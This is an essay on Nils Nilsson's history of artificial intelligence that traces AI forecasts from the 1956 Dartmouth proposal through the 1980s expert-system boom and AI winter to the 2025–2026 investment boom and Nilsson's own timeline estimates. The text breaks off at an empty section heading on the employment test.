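# Nils Nilsson's "The Quest for Artificial Intelligence" as a history of AI's expectations

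## The book, its author and the early predictions, 1956 to 1974

*The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, by Nils Nilsson, is a history of artificial intelligence (AI). Cambridge University Press published it in 2009 with a 2010 copyright date, and Nilsson put a free version online. The book is mostly about ideas and programs, and it explains plainly how the programs work. But Nilsson also recorded half a century of forecasts, including what researchers expected of their work, what their sponsors hoped to get for the money and what critics thought would go wrong.

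### Nilsson and his history

Nils Nilsson (1933–2019) earned his doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in 1958. In 1961 he joined a group working on learning machines at the Stanford Research Institute, later SRI International, where he spent twenty-three years. According to his Stanford University page, he is best known for co-inventing A* and STRIPS and for co-directing the work on Shakey, a mobile robot that used both. A* finds the shortest route to a goal by adding the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, and STRIPS plans a series of actions. He returned to Stanford in 1985 to chair the computer science department, a post he held until 1990.

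The book has thirty-five chapters in eight parts. The first part covers old dreams of artificial helpers, among them Aristotle's remark that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, and early clues from logic, biology and engineering. The second and third parts cover the 1950s to the mid-1970s. The fourth is about the applications of the 1970s and early 1980s, and the fifth is about the big government projects that followed. In the sixth, "Entr'acte", Nilsson interrupts the story to discuss the critics, the problem of scale and the downturn of the 1980s. The last two parts describe the methods that came in from the 1980s onward and the state of the field in 2009.

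Nilsson defines intelligence as the quality that lets an entity "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". The definition is deliberately broad, and by it animals and "smart cameras" have some intelligence. He thinks there are several scales of intelligence, one for each kind of ability and each without sharp breaks. This view lets him include statistics, linguistics and control engineering, but it also makes the early forecasts harder to judge. A machine can be far ahead of people on one scale and far behind on another, and people who predict "human-level" intelligence rarely say which scale they mean.

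In 1982 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wrote that real histories of the field, with the objectivity of historians of science, would come eventually but "certainly not yet". Nilsson quotes him at the end of the preface and answers, "Perhaps it is now." The claim is slightly odd, because Nilsson has just introduced himself as an "insider" with fifty years in the field. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, a survey of writing on the history of machine learning, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog class the book as a "popular history", meaning a practitioner's account without a strict historical method. They think such books give a good overview of decades of work and can inspire students. But they worry about bias, because practitioners tend to dwell on their own past and on technical and financial matters, treat social questions poorly, and may spread false claims without intending to.

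The first of those complaints does not fit Nilsson very well. Stuart Russell, a fellow AI researcher, complained that the book understated Nilsson's own part in the story, though his comment appears on a Stanford page that collects praise for the book and is unlikely to include harsh criticism. Another criticism fits better. In *An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens a 2023 journal issue, historians observe that many early histories covered only small, elite Western academic groups. Nearly everyone in Nilsson's early chapters works at Carnegie, MIT, Stanford, SRI, IBM or Edinburgh.

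Other reviewers mainly considered whether the book is useful. Gündüz (2019) recommended it to both academic and general readers in *Nils J. Nilsson, The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, a short review for a philosophy journal. A blogger's review, *The Quest For Artificial Intelligence* (2013), found it about as comprehensive as a single volume can be but more fragmentary as it nears the present. Most relevant to the forecasts, Nilsson knew many of the forecasters personally, and the US defense agencies whose funding decisions he describes had paid for his own research.

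### What the founders expected

The field got its name from a proposal that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sent to the Rockefeller Foundation in August 1955. They asked for money for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College the next summer. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every aspect of intelligence, including learning, so exactly that a machine could imitate it. The conjecture had no date attached, and a summer's work could not have refuted it. The four also forecast a "significant advance" on at least one of a list of problems if a well-chosen group worked together for a summer. The list included using language, forming abstractions, solving problems then reserved for humans, and getting machines to improve themselves.

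The workshop lasted six weeks, with people coming and going. According to Nilsson, McCarthy said at the fiftieth anniversary in 2006 that the workshop had not lived up to his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought".

One program shown at Dartmouth did work, though. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. It started from five axioms, stored as lists of symbols, and applied permitted transformations to them until it produced the theorem. Because the number of possible transformations is huge, it used heuristic search, which relies on fallible rules of thumb, called heuristics, to choose which steps to try first. Nilsson explains the method with a puzzle in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 frame. A program can list every position reachable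 in one move, then every position reachable from those, and so on. A simple heuristic is to work next on the position with the fewest tiles out of place.

In January 1956 Simon told his class that over Christmas he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine".

The General Problem Solver, which Newell, Shaw and Simon presented in 1959, compared the present situation with the goal and picked an action known to reduce the difference. If something stood in the way of that action, the program treated the obstacle as a new problem and ran a copy of itself to solve it. In Nilsson's example, the goal is to get a boy to school. Driving would work, but the car battery is dead, so the program first solves the problem of getting a battery by calling a mechanic, then returns to the drive. Newell and Simon believed that this procedure would work for a wide variety of problems and that it explained how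 people think. If both beliefs were right, the hard part of building an intelligent machine was over. But somebody had to supply a table matching differences to actions for each new kind of problem.

Other programs supported the same conclusion. James Slagle's calculus program solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT freshman final exams. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted its own scoring of positions as it played, beat a checkers master from Connecticut in 1962.

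In a 1957 talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh, Simon predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. Nilsson lists three more predictions for the same period. A computer would write music, a computer would prove a theorem in mathematics, and a theory in psychology would be set out as a program. Simon also said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Newell, Shaw and Simon described the wider significance of chess the following year, writing that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor".

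Nilsson judges Simon's predictions leniently. He allows that those about music and a theorem could be counted as realized soon after the talk, and notes that the one about a chess champion took forty years. But his paraphrase is easier to satisfy than Simon's own words. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the originals in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Simon had said that critics would accept the music as having "considerable aesthetic value". In the published talk, the theorem was to be important and new, but the Logic Theorist's theorems had been in print since 1910.

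Nilsson quotes a 1968 press release for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which Minsky, who by then led AI work at MIT, predicted that "in 30 years we should have machines whose intelligence is comparable to man's". Nilsson takes the quotation second-hand from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of the field. Muehlhauser found two earlier statements. In 1961, aged 33, Minsky wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon shared the view. In 1967 he dropped the "may" and said he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

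### Why small successes did not carry over

The programs had done well on what Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, called toy problems. Larger problems are harder partly because the number of positions to search grows exponentially with the number of steps to the solution. Suppose every position allows b next steps and the solution lies d steps away. The first level of the search tree then has b positions, the second b², and the last b^d. Together, these levels have b(b^d − 1)/(b − 1) positions, or nodes. The table applies this formula, which Nilsson uses, and assumes a speed of a billion nodes a second.

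| Choices at each step (b) | Depth (d) | Nodes in the tree | Time at a billion nodes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 88,572 | under a thousandth of a second |
| 3 | 20 | about 5.2 billion | about 5 seconds |
| 3 | 30 | about 309 trillion | about three and a half days |
| 10 | 20 | over 10^20 | more than 3,000 years |

(The book mistakenly gives "almost eight billion" for the second row.) This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. The bottom row also shows why a faster computer would help little. A machine a thousand times faster would still need over three years, and three more levels of depth would cancel the gain.

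Cutting the number of steps worth considering does help. If a heuristic could reduce ten choices to three at every step, a search twenty levels deep would shrink from thousands of years to seconds. This is the reply to the pessimists, and some good results support it. In 1996 Richard Korf and Larry Taylor found optimal solutions to random examples of the 24-tile puzzle, the 5 × 5 relative of Nilsson's example. That puzzle has nearly 10^25 reachable positions, too many to search, and the advance came from better estimates of how far a position was from the goal. Jonathan Schaeffer later proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and needed to analyze only about 10^14 of the game's roughly 5 × 10^20 positions.

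Describing a problem differently can sometimes remove the need to search for a solution. One puzzle asks whether dominoes can cover a checkerboard that is missing two opposite corners. Trying out arrangements would take a very long time. But each domino covers one square of each color, and the missing corners are the same color, so dominoes can't cover the board. Saul Amarel did something similar for a family of river-crossing puzzles. In these cases a person found the helpful description, and Nilsson wrote in 2009 that researchers were still studying how to get programs to find their own.

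So the explosion was a serious obstacle but not proof of impossibility. Each way around it depended on knowledge of a particular problem, and supplying knowledge was the second difficulty. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had organized the first conference on machine translation in 1952, illustrated this with the sentence "The box was in the pen." To translate it, a computer has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought it "utterly chimerical" to give a computer an encyclopedia's worth of such facts. Nilsson agrees that computers need them but says most AI researchers would reject Bar-Hillel's conclusion that supplying them was futile.

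Programmers usually got around the problem by restricting what the program had to deal with. A 1961 paper described a program that answered questions about baseball results but did not accept words like "and", "not" and "most", and it called these limits temporary. Nilsson knew of no later version, and remarks that "temporary" restrictions proved very difficult to remove in several other cases. In 1965 Samuel's checkers program played four games each against two players of world championship class and lost all eight.

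### The setbacks

Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose funding. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer translating Russian sentences into English with a small vocabulary and limited grammar. The press release announced an electronic "brain", and funding rose. Ten years later, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. Its members saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Nilsson dates their report to August 1965 in his text, but his endnote gives 1966, the year it was published. The committee recommended funding basic linguistics and aids to human translators, and large-scale funding for fully automatic translation fell sharply.

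Hubert Dreyfus criticized the whole field of AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that early success on simple tasks was no evidence of progress toward intelligence, just as the alchemists' early results had not brought them closer to making gold. He said that people rely on a vague awareness of the whole situation, tolerance for ambiguity and a sense of what is essential, and he did not believe step-by-step rules could reproduce these.

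Historians disagree about how good Dreyfus's critique was. Muehlhauser expected to side with those who dismiss it, but after reading the report he thought Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers had hardly answered the critique and had often misrepresented it when they did. Dreyfus's careless writing made it easier to misrepresent. He often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the day. Taken literally, this would rule out machine intelligence on any digital hardware, when he was only making a forecast about a research program.

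American AI depended heavily on one sponsor, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). In the early 1960s the agency attached few conditions to its money. According to one historian, J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, asked McCarthy what he wanted and gave it to him, though McCarthy remembered some hesitation and "a small contract". In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military-funded research to relate directly to a military function. General-purpose work on intelligence had trouble meeting this requirement, and Nilsson's own robot project, Shakey, was among the projects that had funding problems.

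In Britain the damage came from a report by James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician who did not work in AI. The Science Research Council had asked him to assess the field and published his findings in 1973. Lighthill found that the results had fallen well short of the promises, and he gave the combinatorial explosion as one of the main reasons. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Donald Michie had founded the Edinburgh laboratory in 1965, and his group had a working hand-eye robot. He protested that good work by talented young people had been branded bad science and stopped halfway, and he called this an outrage.

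These decisions hurt basic research more than they hurt the field as a whole. Nilsson thinks the promise of applications kept overall funding up, and he counts the years from roughly 1975 as a boom. Unlike some writers, he does not date the first "AI winter" to about 1973.

Nilsson also doubts the familiar story that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* ended the first wave of interest in neural networks, which are programs of connected units whose connection strengths are learned from examples. The book proved limits on what simple networks could compute, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard textbook that research money for such networks soon dried up as a result. Nilsson's view deserves attention because the SRI group he joined in 1961 built neural network machines. His doubt also affects how one reads the episode as a forecast, because if researchers were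 already losing interest, the decline did not depend on the book's proofs.

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet McCarthy and other AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the best program of the day, Northwestern University's CHESS 4.7, though he lost one game to it. The computer chess champion Simon had predicted was by then eleven years overdue, and did not appear until IBM's Deep Blue in 1997.

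### How typical the optimists were

Nearly every account of early AI mentions Simon and Minsky. Muehlhauser looked up many of the original sources to check whether the whole field made predictions like theirs. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and he found other bold forecasts. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978; by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. But some of the most quoted lines are weaker evidence of widespread hype than they seem.

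Simon said in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he said people would keep jobs that involved rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, or face-to-face service, because their advantage over machines would be greatest there. He was making an economic argument about how people and machines would divide the work, and was not predicting a world without human workers. His claim about the technology was still very strong, and it was wrong.

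The most extreme quotation may have been invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, misspelled the name of the robot Shakey throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described Shakey as fit to wander the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context. Minsky's real statements from 1961 and 1967 are optimistic enough that there is little reason to rely on this one.

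Some people inside the field also had doubts. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Within ten or twenty years, he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve networks. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to win over John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories who had just given a skeptical lecture. Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the time, properly programmed, could read print faster than a human. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1964 he was chairing the ALPAC committee.

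Most early papers on AI contain no forecast of human-level machines. Muehlhauser suspects that skeptical researchers may have had less reason to write their views down. If so, the surviving predictions overstate how hopeful the field was. This seems plausible, but there is little evidence either way, and McCarthy was probably about as hopeful as Simon and Minsky in the early years. His well-known estimate of "five to 500 years" can be traced back only as far as 1977.

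The closest thing to a count is a survey that Michie reported in 1973. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27 percent said within twenty years, 32 percent said twenty to fifty years, and 42 percent said more than fifty. The optimists were a sizable minority, but these answers date from 1972, after ALPAC, Dreyfus and the Mansfield Amendment had had time to influence opinion. No survey is known to have included the same question in 1957 or 1967, when Simon and Minsky were making their predictions.

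## The boom of the 1980s and the AI winter

### Knowledge in place of search

The boom of the 1980s grew out of a chemistry program. Edward Feigenbaum moved to Stanford in 1965 looking for a concrete task he could use to study how scientists reason, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had one. Chemists often know which atoms a molecule contains but not how they are arranged. They can break the molecule up in a mass spectrometer, which sorts the fragments by mass, and infer the arrangement from the fragments. Lederberg already had a procedure, DENDRAL, that listed every arrangement a formula allowed for molecules without rings. The lists were enormous, with 14,715,813 possible structures for one amine with a chain of eighteen carbon atoms.

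Feigenbaum, Lederberg and their colleague Bruce Buchanan added rules they had learned from chemists. One rule was that a certain pattern of peaks in a molecule's spectrum indicated a ketone group. With these rules and the mass spectrum, the program reduced the amine's possible structures to 1,284,792. Adding data from nuclear magnetic resonance left only one. Nilsson uses the example to show the program's power, but it also shows how much the result depended on good data.

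Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from its method of reasoning. He wrote that programs "must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor", and called this the knowledge principle. Newell and Simon had taken the opposite approach with the General Problem Solver. Nilsson notes that the shift to specialist knowledge had a drawback, because researchers turned to narrow problems and away from the general mechanisms of intelligence.

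The approach also worked in medicine. In the early 1970s Buchanan, the medical student Ted Shortliffe and the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen began work on MYCIN, a program to advise physicians on bacterial infections. They interviewed specialists and wrote their knowledge down as IF–THEN rules. According to one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence, with a certainty of 0.6, that it is bacteroides. MYCIN used its rules backward. To check for bacteroides, it found the rules with that conclusion and tried to establish their conditions, either from other rules or by asking the physician. If the physician asked the reason for a question, MYCIN could show the conclusion it was trying to reach.

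By 1978 MYCIN had almost 500 rules. In evaluations, a majority of the judges rated 70 percent of its recommended therapies acceptable. Even Stanford's own faculty generally scored below 75 percent by the same criteria.

Because MYCIN's rules were separate from the program that applied them, someone could in principle replace the medical rules with rules about another subject. William van Melle built a version without the medical rules, and people used it for tax planning and structural engineering, among other things. Programs that give specialist advice by applying rules collected from human experts became known as expert systems. But adding rules was harder than it looked. MYCIN's certainty numbers agreed with probability theory only under restrictive assumptions. A large system could count the same evidence more than once, and people who added new rules often had to adjust the numbers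 on old ones.

### The boom

XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to turn customers' requirements into specifications for building its computers, was the best commercial advertisement for expert systems. The first version had 480 rules, and the company boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), by the historian of computing Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes the start-ups that followed. They sold software tools, advice and special computers for Lisp, the main programming language of AI, and one founder remembered about one appearing each week.

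Membership of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) grew from about 5,000 shortly after its founding to a peak of 16,421 in 1987. Most of the new members came from industry and government and wanted to know what AI could do for them. Nilsson, who ran SRI's AI center in the early 1980s, felt that colleagues in other departments mainly wanted him to "sprinkle a little AI" on their proposals to attract government sponsors. One company advertised in its brochure that expert systems "don't get sick, resign, or take early retirement".

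Japan's government raised expectations further. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, with a ten-year budget of 54.2 billion yen, or about $380 million at the 1990 exchange rate. The goal was a computer that could reason from large stores of knowledge and communicate in ordinary language. Computers of the time could make about 100,000 logical inferences per second, and the project's designers hoped to raise this at least a thousandfold by using many processors at once.

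The project's researchers built parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors. But their software had no notable applications, and ordinary workstations overtook the specialized machines. Evan Tick, a computer scientist who had spent time at the project's institute, still credited the project with major contributions to logic programming and with prompting useful research programs in other countries.

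Those programs began long before anyone could judge the Japanese results. In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning that the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". Feigenbaum told a congressional committee the same year that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". A British committee recommended a £350 million information technology program, the European Community started one called ESPRIT, and American companies formed a research consortium. The American government's main response was DARPA's Strategic Computing program.

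### What Strategic Computing promised and delivered

DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing program between 1983 and 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, describes two incompatible plans for the program. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI together and see which applications became possible. His boss, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress and the armed services would pay only for specific products. Cooper got his way, and the plan included one large application for each service.

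| Application | What DARPA planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's Associate (Air Force) | By 1989, expert systems with 10,000 rules working in real time, and recognition of 200 spoken words in heavy noise | By 1991 Lockheed had six expert systems working together in a combat simulator; the Defense Department did not install them in fighters |
| Battle management (Navy) | Expert systems that could process 10,000 rules a second | The contractors delivered two prototypes in 1990; the Navy did not continue them |
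| Autonomous Land Vehicle (Army) | A 20 km drive at up to 10 km/h in 1985; up to 90 km/h on roads with other vehicles by 1990–91 | A 1 km drive at an average of 3 km/h in 1985; a top speed of 20 km/h in 1987; DARPA canceled the project in 1988 |

The land vehicle had the hardest task because it relied on computer vision. DARPA estimated that the vision system would need to run 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while computers in 1983 ran 30 to 40 million. Dirt, shadows and repair patches on the road caused errors, as did autumn sunlight glinting off pebbles in the tarmac.

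Accounts of the Navy project conflict. Roland and Shiman count it as a success that gave the Navy two useful expert systems. But Rin Saunders, an engineer on the project, told Nilsson in 2007 that the Navy had mothballed the one that monitored the fleet. He said the system could reproduce human planners' judgment in hours rather than days, but the planners were not about to retire, and "in Naval warfare, days are good enough". Saunders had written much more favorably about the project in 1990, but his later account is probably the better guide to what the Navy did with the software. It suggests that an expert system could do its job and still have no users.

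Roland and Shiman conclude that the program's speech and language research met or exceeded its ambitious goals. By the end of the program, systems could recognize 10,000 words spoken by anyone in moderate background noise.

### Why the systems disappointed

Expert systems were brittle, meaning that they failed outside the narrow knowledge their builders had given them. Nilsson repeats a story in which John McCarthy, trying out MYCIN, described a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test done during pregnancy. MYCIN reportedly accepted this because nobody had thought to include the fact that men do not get pregnant. Human specialists usually notice when a case is beyond their knowledge, but an expert system had no way to do so and could give a wrong answer without warning.

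Nilsson compares a person's knowledge to a tree, with common sense as the trunk and lower branches and specialist knowledge growing out of them. Expert systems had some of the specialist knowledge but lacked the common sense beneath it. Bar-Hillel had raised much the same problem with his box in the pen, and specialist rules did not solve it. Doug Lenat, a former Stanford professor, tried to supply the missing knowledge by hand in a project called Cyc. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which he expected Cyc to have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. According to Haigh, Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but Lenat's larger vision never materialized.

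Expert systems also cost more to run than buyers expected. By 1989 the Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert-system rules and the software around them. Many companies had bought expert systems to reduce their need for experts, then found they had to hire new ones to maintain the systems. Few could afford this, particularly when a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

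Strategic Computing's schedule also depended on inventions nobody had made. DARPA paid two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop general-purpose expert-system software that the military projects could adapt. Neither succeeded. Teknowledge's product was late and did less than the company had promised, and the military contractors had to write specialized software for each task. Roland and Shiman contrast the program with the Apollo spacecraft, arguing that managers can plan a complex system when its parts exist or are within reach, but that Strategic Computing's parts still had to be invented. Nilsson agrees that fixed dates for demonstrations discouraged invention, because contractors who had to show something by a deadline used whatever already worked.

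### The winter

Some researchers had feared a downturn. At the AAAI's 1984 convention Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, chaired a panel on the coming "Dark Ages" of AI. He spoke of "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years, and described a worst case for the next five years in which Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles did not work, Japan's project and every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

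McDermott thought his scenario unlikely. Haigh writes that it happened "just as described", which is a little too strong. DARPA gave up on the land vehicle, and Strategic Computing faded from its public documents after 1989. But Japan ran its project for the full ten years and then extended it by two, and Teknowledge and IntelliCorp survived by selling services. Even so, the scenario came closer to what happened than most of the decade's official plans.

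Nilsson reports that DARPA's budget for basic AI and Strategic Computing research fell from $47 million in 1987 to $31 million in 1989. In Roland and Shiman's book, his source, these figures cover only the AI and robotics programs of one DARPA office. That office's new director, the mathematician Jacob Schwartz, made the cuts. However many slaves you put in a galley, he said, "you are not going to row to the moon". He believed that AI was possible in principle but lacked the necessary ideas, and that money could not produce them.

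Spending on expert systems dropped from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990, but Schwartz gave more money to speech recognition and to Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicles, and he began funding research on neural networks. Some researchers found him brutal. A group at Carnegie Mellon spent half an hour showing him three years of progress, and he told them he "didn't see any new ideas". Schwartz canceled one of Nilsson's own projects in 1987, but Nilsson still calls Schwartz's written critique of AI one of the most penetrating.

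By 1996 the AAAI's membership had fallen to between 4,000 and 5,000, about its original size. Several AI companies closed, and some large computer firms ended their AI research. Researchers made fewer bold predictions and moved, in Nilsson's terms, from strong AI, the attempt to mechanize human-level intelligence, to weak AI, which helps people think. Many were content to add "bits of intelligence" to databases, search tools and other ordinary software.

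### Who was to blame, and how bad it was

Nilsson blames the AI winter on inflated expectations. Sponsors in government and industry hoped for far more than AI could do, and some of the fault lay with researchers, who were "motivated to make exaggerated promises". Feigenbaum fits this description fairly well. He had warned Congress about Japan and had co-founded both Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, though Roland and Shiman say the two companies' proposals were the best DARPA received.

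But the record of Strategic Computing suggests that Nilsson blames the sponsors too little. Cooper, a sponsor, insisted on promising specific machines, while Kahn, who was closer to the research, distrusted those promises. Roland and Shiman suspect that the program was always "a triumph of packaging over substance", because nobody gets $1 billion of new money from Congress without promising a lot. DARPA was helping to create the expectations that AI later failed to meet. General reductions in federal spending also contributed to the cuts, and had already squeezed DARPA's computing budget in 1986 and 1987.

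Nilsson defends the field by pointing to useful work from these years. His best example is DART, a logistics planner with roots in Strategic Computing research. It helped the military move people and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia in 1990, before the Gulf War. Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, reportedly said that DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's investment in AI within months. Roland and Shiman report a smaller claim, that it justified what Strategic Computing had spent on AI. Reis had an obvious interest in the larger one. DART was clearly valuable, but it was not among the three applications that DARPA had used to promote Strategic Computing.

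In *Computer technology* (2003), a review of Roland and Shiman's book for Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic thought it would be misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, because its aims were too varied for any simple measure and military technology can take fifteen or twenty years to reach the field. He also complained that Roland and Shiman never gave a plain verdict. They come close to giving two, saying that the program failed to produce machine intelligence and that it probably spent its money as well as any government research program. Both can be true, because the program was respectable as research funding but badly wrong as a forecast of what AI would do by 1990.

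Historians also disagree about whether this was the first AI winter. Many accounts describe an earlier one in the 1970s, after the Lighthill report. Haigh rejects this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Membership of the main special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, much faster than membership of its parent society, the Association for Computing Machinery. Haigh thinks the cuts mostly hurt a few elite laboratories, whose members later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. He counts Nilsson among the insiders who have organized the history of AI around changes in government funding.

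Nilsson agrees with him here, though, and reserves the term "AI winter" for the late 1980s, even though the earlier cuts hurt his own group. In April 1975 his SRI group demonstrated a program that could talk an apprentice through assembling an air compressor. They wanted to go on to jeep engines, but a DARPA manager saw no near-term military use and ended the project later that year. George Heilmeier, then the agency's director, complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". Roland and Shiman call this period the "AI Autumn", which seems about right. Membership figures measure interest in a field rather than the funding of its leading laboratories, but they make it hard to believe that AI as a whole was shrinking.

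Nilsson says the 1980s AI winter lasted "only for a season", while Haigh calls it a two-decade slump. Haigh's evidence is partly about the term "artificial intelligence", which appeared in books less than a third as often by 2010 as at its peak. He also notes that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, between 1995 and 2010. Nilsson is thinking of the research, which continued and became more mathematical. Haigh accepts that his measures probably understate this research, since work on neural networks went on under names like "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

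### The boom of 2025–2026

The current investment boom shares some of these features on a vastly larger scale. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The largest cloud companies were also on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. Those profits are uncertain. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) raised doubts about one of the leading companies, and the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the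 signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The best argument against the comparison is that the technology now works. Expert systems failed outside their specialties, whereas today's models write software, prove major theorems and answer questions on almost any subject, and more than a billion people use AI. Much of the money also comes from large companies with other businesses, so no single official could cut it off as Schwartz did. But useful technology can still earn too little to repay its investors. A financial crash like the one that closed the AI companies of the 1980s is quite possible, though a loss of faith in the technology itself looks much less likely.

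## What Nilsson expected in 2009

Nilsson opens his last chapter, "The Quest Continues", with dates that AI experts gave in a 1973 survey. After recording fifty years of other people's forecasts, he says he hesitates to make any prediction that is not fairly obvious. He makes one large exception, predicting that people will someday build machines whose intelligence equals and exceeds that of humans "in all of its manifestations". Later in the chapter he says this will "probably be sometime in this century", and he declines to be more precise.

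### The argument for the prediction

Nilsson gives two reasons. The first is that humans are machines, "for what else could we be?" The second is that people will eventually build machines that can do whatever humans do, because employers want something cheaper than human workers and scientists trying to understand the brain will keep building computer models of it.

The first reason is more a rhetorical question than an argument, but Nilsson defends it earlier in the book. Critics of AI often say that the brain is not a computer, because brain cells work in parallel with analog signals while a computer handles binary digits mostly one after another. Nilsson answers that they are comparing the brain with one low-level description of one kind of computer. At a higher level, a program can consist of many parts working at once. He was a little more careful with students. In the slides for a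 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, he presented Newell and Simon's claim that a computer has all the means needed for intelligent action, and added, "But, it's just a hypothesis!"

Even if humans are machines, they may not be clever enough to build another as good. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, has argued that an artificial brain would resemble ours only if it went through a very similar evolutionary history. Nilsson can fairly answer that his prediction concerns what machines will be able to do, and a machine need not resemble a brain to do a person's work. His second reason is also sound as far as it goes, since AI research continued even though sponsors lost interest more than once.

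Neither reason helps to date the machines' arrival, though. Both applied equally in 1957, when Simon made his predictions, since humans were machines then too and employers already wanted cheaper labor. They therefore can't show that the machines will arrive in this century rather than the next. Nilsson judged that they "probably" would, but the chapter does not explain how he reached that judgment.

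### The dates he gave elsewhere

Nilsson was more specific about timing outside the book. In the abstract of a talk, *Routes to the Summit*, he compared the field to a mountaineering expedition that had set out some fifty years earlier. He wrote that most of the remaining climbers agreed that reaching the top "might even take another fifty years or longer".

Nilsson gave probabilities to Alexander Kruel, who questioned researchers about AI and its risks from 2011 to 2013. Gyrodiot (2020) later collected the interviews on the forum LessWrong as *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe. Nilsson replied that intelligence has too many parts for one answer, and that machines were already better than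 people at chess and calculus. He instead estimated when AI would be able to do around 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people do. He gave 2030 for a 10 percent chance, 2050 for 50 percent and 2100 for 90 percent, and called these answers "maybe hasty".

These dates fit the book's "probably" and are later than those given by most people Kruel interviewed. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, the median answers of the twenty people who gave full figures were 2025, 2035 and 2070. But Kruel usually asked about AI as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and a machine could do all of that and still be unable to clean a hotel room. Nilsson had chosen a harder milestone, so he may have been no more pessimistic than the others.

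### The employment test

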